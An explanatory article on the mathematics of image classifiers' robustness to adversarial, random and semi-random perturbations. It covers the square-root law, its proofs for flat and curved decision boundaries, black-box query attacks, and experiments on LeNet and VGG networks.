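# Robustness to perturbations confined to random low-dimensional subspaces

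## Worst-case, random and semi-random perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output for it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the standard example, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that looks identical to people. Researchers had shown this weakness in simple spam filters by 2004, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Adversarial examples became a large field of study after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found them in deep image-classification networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

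The same networks keep their labels under random noise many times larger than the deliberate change. In the intermediate, semi-random case, an attacker may search as thoroughly as they like, but only among combinations of a limited number of randomly drawn directions. A short and fairly exact rule gives the size of the change this attacker needs. The rule is useful in practice because attackers who cannot look inside a model often explore it by trying random changes.

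### Inputs, boundaries and distances

A digital image made up of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has three numbers per pixel, so d = 150,528. A classifier maps each point to a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie, and crossing it changes the predicted label.

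A perturbation is another list of d numbers, which the attacker adds to the input. Its Euclidean length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. In so many dimensions, tiny changes can add up to a surprisingly large norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.007 in each of the 150,528 numbers is invisible, yet its norm is about 2.7, roughly that of a perturbation that changes just seven numbers from 0 to 1.

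The worst-case norm, r\*, is the length of the shortest perturbation in any direction that changes the label. It varies between inputs, and equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary if we count a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary as changing the label.

### The gap between chosen changes and noise

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial and random perturbations on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of the classifier they targeted to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, left 51% of the digits correctly labelled.

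Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, also measured this gap for a linear classifier trained to tell a handwritten 4 from a 5, with every image scaled to length 1. The average distance from an image to the classifier's boundary was 0.08. They then increased the length of random perturbations until one in a hundred changed the label, which happened at 0.97 on average. That is almost the length of the image itself, and more than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72.

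The gap has persisted through a decade of larger networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, includes a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained in the ordinary way on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 94.9% on clean images and about 0% under attack. Of the images it labels correctly, 97.6% keep their label under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, but only 47% do when the noise reaches 0.12.

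An early explanation rests on the gradient of a score with respect to the input, a list of d slopes that give the rate at which the score changes with each input number. As a vector, the gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks behave almost linearly near a given input, so many tiny changes, each with the sign given by the gradient, add up to one large change in the output. In their attack on GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, a single step that altered each input number by 0.007 changed the label.

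Unlike a worst-case perturbation, random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so on average it pushes the input neither towards the boundary nor away from it. An MNIST network with no special training mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial images. Networks they trained on randomly perturbed digits did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, whereas training on adversarial images cut the error to 17.9%. Any particular draw of noise can still push the input slightly towards or away from the boundary, however, and the size of that push determines how much noise a classifier tolerates.

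### One formula for three regimes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, put the deliberate change and the random one into a single definition. Take a subspace S of the input space, that is, everything one can reach by adding up multiples of some given directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and m independent directions give a subspace of m dimensions. Then define

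r_S = the smallest ‖r‖ such that r lies in S and x + r has a different label from x,

where x is the input and ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of r. The three regimes differ only in the choice of S.

If S is the whole space, the attacker may change the input in any way, and r_S is the worst-case norm r\*. If S is a line in a random direction, the attacker can choose only how far to move along it, forwards or backwards, and r_S measures robustness to random noise. The semi-random regime lies between these two cases. S is then a random m-dimensional subspace, spanned by m independent directions drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and the semi-random perturbation is the shortest one in S that changes the label.

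In the semi-random setting, the only random step is drawing the subspace S, which is done without regard to the classifier or the image. The definition then assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computation, who finds the smallest perturbation in S that changes the classifier's label. The semi-random norm is the size of that perturbation, which a particular attack may well fail to find.

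Suppose an input in three-dimensional space lies at distance 1 from a flat, infinite decision boundary. The worst-case perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 1. A random line through the input almost certainly meets the boundary too, but usually at a slant, so the perturbation along it must be longer: more than 2 for half of all lines, and more than 10 for the one in ten that run nearly parallel to the boundary. A random plane through the input meets the boundary in a whole line of points, and the attacker can choose the nearest. The perturbation is then shorter than 1.16 for half of all planes, and longer than 2 for only about 13%.

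An image space has far more directions that run along the decision boundary than a low-dimensional space does, so a random line is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat enough near the input, the semi-random norm is about √(d/m) times the worst-case norm r\*, where d is the input dimension and m is the subspace dimension. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d = 150,528, so the semi-random norm is about 388/√m times r\*.

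| Regime | Dimension m | What is random | What the attacker chooses | Predicted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 | the line | the distance along it | about 388 r\* |
| Semi-random | 10 | the subspace | the best point in it | about 123 r\* |
| Semi-random | 1,505 (1% of d) | the subspace | the best point in it | about 10 r\* |
| Worst case | 150,528 | nothing | any point at all | r\* |

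The value for a single random line is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the actual value varies with the line's direction, as in the three-dimensional picture. This variation shrinks as the subspace dimension m grows.

The 2016 paper compares the three kinds of perturbation on one photograph of a cauliflower, using VGG-F, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Each perturbation changed the label to "artichoke". The random noise was plainly visible, the semi-random perturbation with m = 10 was much less so, and the worst-case perturbation was the smallest. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude from the square root that a subspace of 1% of the dimensions is enough to reduce the required change to ten times r\*, which may still be too small to see when r\* is tiny. A classifier that is very fragile in the worst case is then also fragile under perturbations that are, in their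 words, "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial".

### Attackers who cannot read the gradient

The semi-random regime matters because a common type of attack comes close to searching for the best perturbation in a random subspace, even though nothing requires the attacker to do so.

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system and so can compute the gradient exactly, which for a neural network takes about as much computation as running it a few times. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and see what the system returns, as a customer of an online image-recognition service does. The system returns class scores in a score-based attack and only the predicted class in a label-only attack, which NIST and many papers call decision-based. Service providers can limit or charge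 for queries, so an attacker has a query budget as well as a perturbation budget, ε, the largest norm the perturbation may have.

A score-based attacker can still estimate the gradient by finite differences. They increase one input number by a small step and divide the change in the score by the size of the step. *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes how the earliest attacks of this sort went through all d numbers one at a time, which took a prohibitive number of queries. Querying on both sides of the input for each number takes 2d queries, the count given in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018). For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about 301,000 queries to estimate the gradient at a single point.

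The usual remedy is to probe fewer directions and to draw them at random. A search direction is any direction along which the attacker probes the model to learn the slope of its output. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the estimator that many score-based attacks share:

gradient estimate = (1/m) × the sum, over i = 1 to m, of [g(x + μuᵢ) − g(x)] / μ × uᵢ.

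Here g is the margin, the top class probability minus the runner-up, which is zero on the decision boundary. The uᵢ are m random search directions, and μ is a small step. The fraction is the measured slope of the margin along uᵢ. The estimate is a sum of the search directions, weighted most heavily toward those along which the margin changed most. The attacker moves the input in the direction opposite the estimate to shrink the margin, then repeats. The algorithm in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) differs only in probing both x + μuᵢ and x − μuᵢ, which takes two queries per direction.

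The gradient estimate is a weighted sum of m directions, so it lies in their span and cannot contain any component of the true gradient outside it, whatever weights the attacker chooses. If the attacker takes several steps and draws fresh directions for each, the total change to the image lies in the span of all the directions used so far. The formula's Gaussian vectors have directions that are uniform on the sphere and are drawn without regard to the classifier, so their span is a random subspace as defined above. The semi-random norm is therefore the shortest length at which a perturbation built from these directions can change the label, and an attacker with imperfect slopes will need a longer one.

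The same argument can apply to attacks that never estimate a gradient. In the random-search attacks that Javeri and colleagues describe, the attacker tries one search direction at a time and keeps the step only if it shrinks the margin. The final perturbation is the sum of the accepted steps, so it lies in the span of the directions tried. In a label-only attack, the attacker learns only which side of the boundary each probe fell on, but a perturbation built from random probes still lies in their span.

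The perturbation stays exactly in the subspace if the attacker only adds up sampled directions and rescales the sum to fit a Euclidean budget. It generally leaves the subspace if the attacker clips pixels to their legal range or keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient estimate, as attacks with a per-pixel limit often do. An attacker may also favour certain directions, such as smooth patterns or square patches, hoping that the gradient has a larger component along them than along uniformly random directions. The subspace is then no longer uniformly random, and the law does not directly apply.

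NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. By the square-root law, an attacker limited to 1,000 uniformly random directions in 150,528 dimensions would need a perturbation at least twelve times as long as the worst case. Either the budget ε is large enough to allow that, or the successful attackers choose their directions better than chance. To tell which, we need to know how many random directions m bring √(d/m) times r\* below ε, and whether the law holds for the curved boundaries of real networks.

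## The square-root law for flat boundaries, 2015–2016

The square-root law is a theorem when the decision boundary is flat, and its proof needs little more than the geometry of a sphere. Linear classifiers have flat boundaries. With two classes, such a classifier labels an input x of d numbers by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the dot product, the sum of each input number times its weight. The boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, and w is perpendicular to it. The vector of length 1 in the direction of w is the boundary's unit normal.

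### One random direction, 2015

Szegedy and colleagues had observed the gap between chosen and random perturbations in neural networks. Fawzi and colleagues gave the first proof of such a gap in 2015, for linear classifiers with two classes. They measured robustness to noise through a tolerance p. For a given input, they took the largest length η at which a noise vector, drawn uniformly from all vectors of that length, changes the label with probability at most p. For any p below 1/12, they proved that

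√d / √(2 ln(2/p)) × r\* ≤ η ≤ √d / √(1 − 12p) × r\*,

and the same holds if one averages η and r\* over the data. At p = 0.01 the two limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d times r\*. A sharper form of the upper limit, 1/√(1 − (12p)^(1/d)), brings it down to about 0.69√d when d is large.

The proof measures a cap on a sphere. A noise vector of length η changes the label if it moves the input towards the boundary by at least r\*. After rescaling the noise to length 1, the condition is that its component along the normal must be at least τ = r\*/η. The unit vectors that satisfy this form a cap, so the probability of a label change is the cap's share of the sphere's surface. Fawzi and colleagues bound that share from both sides:

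(1/12)(1 − τ²)^d ≤ share ≤ 2 exp(−τ²d/2).

Both limits depend almost entirely on the product τ²d. For the cap to cover a fixed share p of the sphere as d grows, τ must therefore shrink like 1/√d, which makes η grow like √d times r\*. The restriction on p comes from the factor 1/12 on the left.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. Images in one class contain a single vertical line, images in the other contain a single horizontal line, and the first class is slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels separates the classes perfectly by brightness, without using the direction of the line. They set the brightness difference so that every image lies at distance 0.1 from this classifier's boundary, whatever the image size. The noise the classifier tolerates at p = 0.01 grows with image size, and for images of 2,500 pixels it is at least 15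 times the worst-case norm.

Most of the paper is about why r\* is small. If the average images of the two classes lie close together, no accurate linear classifier can keep its boundary far from the data. The average distance from the data to the boundary is at most roughly half the distance between the two average images, plus a term proportional to the error rate. For the handwritten 4s and 5s, half the distance between the averages was 0.14, about a fifth of the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit. The √d result explains why a classifier with such a small margin is still robust to noise.

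The theorem covered only linear classifiers with two classes and a single random direction. It therefore did not apply to an attacker who searches among several directions, and the paper left the multi-class case for future work. The paper's experiments also tested polynomial classifiers, whose boundaries curve, and found gaps of 10 to 24 times, as large as those for linear classifiers. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, credit the √d factor jointly to this paper and its 2016 successor, and extend it to other kinds of noise.

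### Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues allowed any number of classes and any subspace dimension. Their first theorem concerns affine classifiers, in which each of L classes has its own weights and constant and the highest score wins. Fix such a classifier and an input, draw a random m-dimensional subspace S, and choose a small number δ. Then, with probability greater than 1 − 2(L + 1)δ,

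√ζ₁ × √(d/m) × r\* ≤ r_S ≤ √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × r\*,

where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),

ζ₂ = 1 / max{ δ^(2/m)/e , 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))) }.

The probability is only over the random choice of S. A smaller δ gives more confidence but a wider interval. As m grows with δ held constant, ζ₁ and ζ₂ both tend to 1 and the interval closes around √(d/m) times r\*. Neither ζ₁ nor ζ₂ depends on d, so for a subspace of 1,500 dimensions, the bounds on the semi-random norm are about as tight in a million dimensions as in a hundred thousand.

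### The shortest perturbation inside a subspace

The proof first considers a single rival class, with no randomness. Let z be the rival's weights minus the predicted class's weights, and let the gap be the predicted class's score minus the rival's before any perturbation. A perturbation r reduces this difference by z·r, so the label changes once z·r reaches the gap.

If r has to lie in S, only the part of z inside S can contribute to this dot product. That part is the projection of z onto S, written Pz, and z·r = Pz·r for every r in S. The most efficient r points along Pz, and it reaches the gap when its length is

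r_S = gap / ‖Pz‖.

With the whole space available the projection changes nothing, and the length is r\* = gap / ‖z‖. Dividing one by the other removes the gap:

r\* / r_S = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖.

The right-hand side is the length of the unit normal's projection onto S. Because the gradient of a linear score difference is z, this length is also the alignment ρ, the share of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace. For a single flat boundary, r_S = r\*/ρ therefore holds exactly for every subspace, random or not.

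For example, in three dimensions, let z = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and let the gap be 3, so that r\* = 1. If an attacker can change only the first two coordinates, then Pz = (2, 1, 0), which has length √5 ≈ 2.24. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap is then (1.2, 0.6, 0), of length 1.34. This matches r\* divided by the alignment, since the alignment is 2.24/3 ≈ 0.745 and 1/0.745 ≈ 1.34.

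### Exchanging the random subspace for a random vector

The remaining question is how long the projection of a given unit vector, here the unit normal, onto a random m-dimensional subspace will be. Fawzi and colleagues answer it with an argument from Dasgupta and Gupta's *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (2002). Rotating the subspace and the vector together does not change the length of the projection. Rotating the random subspace onto the first m coordinate axes carries the unit normal to a uniformly random point on the sphere. The length of the projection therefore has the same distribution as the length of the first m coordinates of a random unit vector.

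One reviewer of the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues asked why the directions had to be uniformly random, since the paper and its supplement did not seem to use that assumption, but this step does. If S were the span of the pixels in the top rows of an image, the alignment would depend on how much weight the classifier puts on those rows. If it gave them no weight, the alignment would be 0 and no change to those rows would alter the label. The alignment would be 1 if the classifier used only those rows, and restricting the attacker to S would then not increase the size of the perturbation needed to change the label. A uniformly random subspace has no preferred directions, so the alignment has the same distribution for every flat boundary.

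### Concentration around m/d

The squares of the d coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. If the vector is uniformly random, each square has mean 1/d, so the first m of them add up to m/d on average. The alignment is therefore about √(m/d) and the semi-random norm is about √(d/m) times r\*, which is the square-root law in rough form.

To turn the average into a guarantee, one has to show that the squared length rarely strays far from m/d. Dasgupta and Gupta build the random unit vector by drawing d independent standard Gaussian numbers g₁, ..., g_d and dividing the list by its length. The event that the squared length is at most β times its mean, for some β below 1, then becomes

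βm (g₁² + ... + g_d²) − d (g₁² + ... + g_m²) ≥ 0.

Call the left-hand side Q. For any positive t, the probability that Q ≥ 0 is at most the average of exp(tQ), because exp(tQ) is at least 1 whenever Q ≥ 0 and is never negative. Since the Gaussians are independent, this average splits into a product of d simple factors, each with a known formula. Choosing the t that makes the product smallest gives

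probability ≤ β^(m/2) × (1 + (1 − β)m/(d − m))^((d − m)/2) ≤ exp( (m/2)(1 − β + ln β) ).

The same expression bounds the probability that the squared length is at least β times its mean when β is above 1. The last step uses only the inequality 1 + x ≤ exp(x) and removes d from the bound. For m = 1,505, the squared length falls 20% or more below its mean with probability under 3 in 100 million. For m = 10, the bound on the same event is 0.89, which barely constrains it.

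Fawzi and colleagues then find values of β that reduce the bound to δ. For the upper limit they use 1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m, which is 1/ζ₁. For the lower limit they use the larger of δ^(2/m)/e and 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))), which is why the definition of ζ₂ contains a maximum. The first expression is larger for small m but never exceeds 1/e, so they need the second, which tends to 1, for large m. A longer projection means a shorter perturbation, so the upper limit on the projection gives the lower limit on r_S, and the lower limit on the projection gives the upper limit on r_S. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), which studies single perturbations that change the labels of most images, reuses this lemma with the same two limits.

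### From one rival to many

In a classifier with L classes, a flat boundary with its own normal separates the predicted class from each of the other L − 1 classes. The label changes as soon as a perturbation crosses any of these boundaries. Both r\* and r_S are therefore minimums over these boundaries, and the minimum for r\* may occur at a different boundary than the minimum for r_S.

The attacker can always target the class whose boundary is nearest in the full space, so the upper limit on r_S holds whenever the projection of that boundary's normal is not unusually short. The lower limit requires a condition on every rival class at once, because an unusually long projection of any rival's normal could bring that rival's boundary closer than the limit. By the union bound, the chance that at least one projection is unusually long is no more than the sum of the separate chances.

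Fawzi and colleagues allow a failure probability of 2δ per class, covering projections that are too short or too long. They count it once for the upper bound and L times for the lower, for 2(L + 1)δ in all. A total of Lδ would be enough, because only one kind of failure matters for each bound and there are only L − 1 rival classes. The difference is small in practice, since δ enters ζ₁ and ζ₂ mainly through its logarithm.

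The logarithm also limits the effect of having many classes. Dasgupta and Gupta used the lemma similarly to show that a random projection of n points into a number of dimensions proportional to ln n can nearly preserve all pairwise distances. For the classifier, the lemma applies to the normals of the boundaries with rival classes instead of the differences between points.

### What the theorem guarantees for an ImageNet-sized image

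This example again uses a 224 by 224 colour image, with d = 150,528, and a classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The theorem bounds the semi-random norm within a range around √(d/m) times r\*, and the width of that range depends on δ.

The 2016 paper plots ζ₁ and ζ₂ at δ = 0.05 and notes that both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. At that δ, however, the probability in the theorem is 1 − 0.1(L + 1), which is 0.7 for two classes, zero for nine, and about −99 for 1,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for nine or more classes. For 1,000 classes, 95% confidence requires 2 × 1,001 × δ = 0.05, or δ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

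With this δ and m = 1,505, 1/ζ₁ is 1.182 and 1/ζ₂ is 0.833, so the semi-random norm lies between 9.2 and 11.0 times r\*. With ten classes instead of 1,000, the range is 9.4 to 10.7, so a hundredfold increase in the number of classes widens it only modestly.

The table compares the theorem's interval with the actual spread for a single flat boundary, derived from the exact distribution of the projection. All values are multiples of r\*.

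| Subspace dimension m | √(d/m) | Theorem 1, 1,000 classes, 95% confidence | Middle 95% of random subspaces, one boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 72 to 26 million | 173 to 12,400 |
| 10 | 123 | 54 to 584 | 86 to 215 |
| 100 | 38.8 | 28 to 63 | 34 to 45 |
| 1,505 (1% of d) | 10.0 | 9.2 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 10.4 |
| 15,053 (10% of d) | 3.16 | 3.08 to 3.25 | 3.13 to 3.20 |

The last two columns measure slightly different things, because the theorem allows for 999 rival classes and the final column for only one. Extra rivals can only shorten the perturbation, so the upper ends of the ranges in the final column are the better guide to how large a perturbation an unlucky attacker may need. The difference hardly matters for m in the thousands, but it does for m = 10, where the theorem allows a tenfold range even though most subspaces fall within a factor of two of the square-root value.

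The theorem fixes one input before drawing S, but for an affine classifier a single draw can work for every input. The image affects which rival class is nearest and how large the gaps are, but the normals depend only on the weights, so their alignments with S are the same for every image. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 normals, one for each pair of classes. Applying the union bound to all of them at m = 1,505 gives a range of 9.0 to 11.3 times r\*, with 95% confidence that it holds for every possible image. An attacker who reuses one random subspace across many images therefore runs little extra risk of a bad draw, at least while the boundaries are flat and m is large.

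### A single random line

At m = 1 the theorem's interval runs from 72 times r\* to 26 million times r\*. Some of that width comes from conservative bounds, but the norm itself also varies enormously from one line to another.

The alignment of a random line is just the size of one coordinate of a random unit vector. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, proves that this coordinate, multiplied by √d, approaches a standard Gaussian variable as d grows. The reason is the construction used above: a list of d standard Gaussians has length close to √d, so dividing it by its length turns the first entry g into roughly g/√d. For a single flat boundary the perturbation along a random line therefore has length

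r_S ≈ √d × r\* / |g|.

This formula reproduces the 2015 measurements with no free parameters. The noise in that setting is a vector rather than a line, so half of all noise vectors point away from the boundary and never change the label, however long they are. At a tolerance of 1%, the label changes for the one vector in a hundred with g above 2.33, so the noise length should be √d/2.33 times the worst-case norm. For the 784 pixels of a standard handwritten digit, this ratio is 12.0. Fawzi and colleagues measured average lengths of 0.97 for the noise and 0.08 for the worst case, a ratio of 12.1. For a linear classifier separating aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, the predicted ratio is 23.8, and the measured lengths of 0.94 and 0.04 give 23.5. The agreement is partly luck, since the smaller length in each pair has only one significant digit. These are the only measurements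 in the two papers that combine exactly flat boundaries with real images, because the 2016 experiments included no affine classifier, as the reviewer who asked about uniform sampling also pointed out.

When the attacker may move either way along a random line, the distance to the boundary depends on |g|, whose median is 0.674. The median perturbation is therefore about 1.5√d times r\*, or 575 times r\* for the ImageNet-sized image. The factor √d, which is 388 here, understates the typical distance, and only 32% of lines reach the boundary within 388 times r\*. One line in ten reaches it within 236 times r\*, and another one in ten needs more than 3,080 times r\*.

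For a two-class linear classifier, the mean perturbation over all random lines is infinite. The chance that the perturbation exceeds T times √d r\* is about 0.8/T for large T. Every time T doubles, the chance halves, so the lines in each successive doubling add about the same amount to the mean, and there are infinitely many doublings. If an experimenter averaged r_S/r\* over more and more random lines, the average would jump upwards whenever a line ran nearly parallel to the boundary, and it would never settle. The 2015 definition avoids this problem because its tolerance picks out a quantile.

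A second random direction makes the mean finite. At m = 2 it is about 486 times r\*, well above the 274 that √(d/2) gives. By m = 10 the mean is 133, about 8% above the square-root value of 123, and the excess shrinks roughly as 3/(4m). A third class also makes the mean finite on a single line if its boundary is not parallel to that of the second, because lines nearly parallel to both boundaries, the only ones that travel very far without changing the label, are rare enough.

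## Curved boundaries and the test on image networks, 2016–2018

The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, and an attacker confined to a random subspace has to move a long way along it before crossing. In a subspace of 1% of the dimensions, the shortest path to a flat boundary is about ten times r\*, and nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, even a gentle curve can put the boundary out of reach or bring it closer. In a 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues worked out how curved the boundary can be while the square-root law still holds, and tested the law on four trained networks.

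### Curvature as the size of a ball

For a curve drawn on paper, the curvature at a point is one over the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A surface in many dimensions bends by different amounts in different directions, and Fawzi and colleagues wanted a single number that also accounts for what the surface does farther away. They take a point p on the boundary between classes i and j and find the largest ball that lies wholly on the side of class i and touches the boundary at p. They do the same on the side of class j and keep the smaller of the two radii. Then

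κ = 1 / (the smallest such radius over all points p on the boundary).

A single flat boundary has room for balls of any size on both sides, so κ = 0. If the boundary consists of spheres of radius R that lie far enough apart, κ = 1/R. Because the whole ball has to fit, κ can be large even where the boundary does not bend. Suppose class j occupies a slab of width w between two flat, parallel walls. The largest ball inside the slab has radius w/2, so κ = 2/w. In general, κ is at least as large as the boundary's maximum ordinary curvature, and it may be much larger.

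Fawzi and colleagues define κ separately for each pair of classes, ignoring the other classes. The full decision boundary of a classifier with many classes has corners where the boundaries with two other classes meet, and no ball can touch the tip of a corner from inside it. A single κ for the whole boundary would therefore be infinite for most classifiers, including linear ones, for which the square-root law holds.

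### A boundary shaped like a sphere

A sphere is the simplest boundary on which to see how much curvature the law can stand. Suppose the rival class fills a ball of radius R, and the input lies outside it at distance r. The attacker moves a distance s along the best direction in the subspace. The alignment ρ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest route to the ball, so the attacker gains sρ towards the boundary. Meanwhile the ball's surface curves away by about s²/(2R). The label changes when

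sρ − s²/(2R) ≥ r.

The left-hand side reaches its maximum, Rρ²/2, at s = Rρ. If r exceeds this maximum, no perturbation in the subspace reaches the ball, however long it is. For a random subspace, ρ² is about m/d, so the subspace typically misses the ball once r/R exceeds about m/(2d). The limit depends on m/d rather than its square root because the surface falls away with the square of the distance travelled.

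If the input's own class fills the ball instead and the input lies just inside it, the surface curves towards the input. The minus sign becomes a plus, and the perturbation is shorter than the law predicts. The table gives the typical semi-random norm in both cases for m = 1,505 and d = 150,528, in multiples of r\*.

| Radius of the ball | Rival class fills the ball | Input's class fills the ball |
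|---|---|---|
| infinite (flat) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 r\* | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| 600 r\* | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| 200 r\* | about 18, and two in five subspaces miss | 8.3 |
| 100 r\* | practically all subspaces miss | 7.3 |

Smaller subspaces require much flatter boundaries. With m = 10, a random subspace typically misses the ball unless the ball's radius is more than about 30,000 r\*. When the input is instead inside the ball, curvature removes much of the robustness to noise. If the ball's radius is 100 r\*, every line through the input leaves the ball within about 14 r\* in its shorter direction, whereas a typical random line would run for hundreds of times r\* before crossing a flat boundary. The tolerance to random noise that networks show in practice therefore reflects the shape of their boundaries as well as the number of dimensions.

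### Theorem 2 and Corollary 1

The 2016 paper's second theorem extends this reasoning to any smooth boundary. Take one rival class, and let r be the distance from the input to the boundary with that class and r_S the semi-random norm when only those two classes count. If the curvature of this boundary satisfies

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × m/d,

then with probability greater than 1 − 4δ

(1 − 0.625 κr ζ₂ d/m) × √ζ₁ × √(d/m) ≤ r_S / r ≤ (1 + 2.25 κr ζ₂ d/m) × √ζ₂ × √(d/m),

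where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the same functions of m and δ as for flat boundaries. If κ = 0, both brackets equal 1 and the flat result returns.

The proof bounds r_S using two balls that touch the boundary at the point closest to the input, one on the rival's side and one on the input's side. Any perturbation that enters the rival's ball changes the label, so the smallest length needed to enter it is an upper bound on r_S. Any perturbation that stays inside the ball on the input's side does not change the label, so the smallest length needed to leave that ball is a lower bound. Finding each bound is a problem about a sphere, and the best direction in the subspace is the same for a sphere as for the flat surface tangent to it at the closest point.

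The plane containing this direction and the shortest route to the boundary cuts the sphere in a circle. Let θ be the angle between the two directions. The circle's tangent line at the nearest boundary point is a distance r/cos θ away along the attacker's direction. Fawzi and colleagues solve the quadratic equation for the circle and show that the attacker's distance to the circle is between 1 − 0.625 κr tan²θ and 1 + 2.25 κr tan²θ times the distance to the tangent, where the upper limit requires tan²θ to be at most 0.2/(κr). The two distances are therefore close if the circle curves gently and the attacker does not approach it at too shallow an angle. In a random subspace cos θ is the alignment, so by the projection lemma from the flat case, tan²θ is at most ζ₂d/m with high probability. Substituting this bound gives the theorem.

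Corollary 1 covers all L classes at once. If the curvature condition holds for each rival class that matters, then with probability greater than 1 − 4(L + 2)δ

0.875 × √ζ₁ × √(d/m) × r\* ≤ r_S ≤ 1.45 × √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × r\*,

where r\* and r_S are now the norms for the full classifier. The new factors are the theorem's brackets at the largest curvature that the condition allows: 1 − 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.875 and 1 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.45. A rival class does not matter if its boundary lies farther away than the upper limit in the corollary, since the attacker will almost surely have reached the nearest class by then. Without this exemption the corollary would be useless for most classifiers, because a class that shares no boundary with the predicted one is infinitely far away and could never meet the condition.

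For an ImageNet-sized image, 1,000 classes, m = 1,505 and 95% confidence, ζ₂ is about 1.21. The condition then requires balls with a radius of about 600 r\* at the nearest boundary, and the corollary puts the semi-random norm between 8.0 and 15.9 times r\*. The sphere calculation gives 9.3 to 11.0 for the same radius, so the theorem's constants are conservative. The condition is less conservative, because if a boundary is only three times as curved as it allows, there may be no perturbation in the subspace that reaches the rival class. The boundary with a more distant class must be flatter in proportion to its distance, so one at 10 r\* needs a radius of about 6,000 r\*. For m = 10, the required radius at the nearest boundary grows to about two million times r\*, because d/m is 150 times larger and ζ₂ rises to about 26.

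The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, but ReLU networks, including the two VGG networks in the experiment, have boundaries made of flat facets joined at kinks. No ball can touch a kink from inside, so κ is infinite for these networks and the theorem as stated does not cover them. But the proof needs the two balls only at the point closest to the input, whereas κ is defined by the worst point anywhere on the boundary. A large ball that touches a facet at the closest point can clear slight kinks farther along the boundary, so the proof still works for many piecewise-flat boundaries.

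### The experiment on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on the MNIST digits and again on CIFAR-10, and on VGG-F and VGG-19, two larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new random subspace for every image, and searched for both the worst-case and the semi-random perturbation. They used a method similar to DeepFool, an attack that some of them had published earlier, which repeatedly replaces the boundary by a flat approximation and steps towards it until the label changes. They then computed

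β = √(m/d) × the average of r_S / r\* over the images,

which should be 1 if the square-root law is exact. The table shows their means and standard deviations. The rows marked "flat" give the values that a single, perfectly flat boundary would produce, calculated from the exact distribution of the projection.

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
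| flat, d = 784 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.24 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| flat, d = 3,072 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.08 | 1.02 ± 0.11 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
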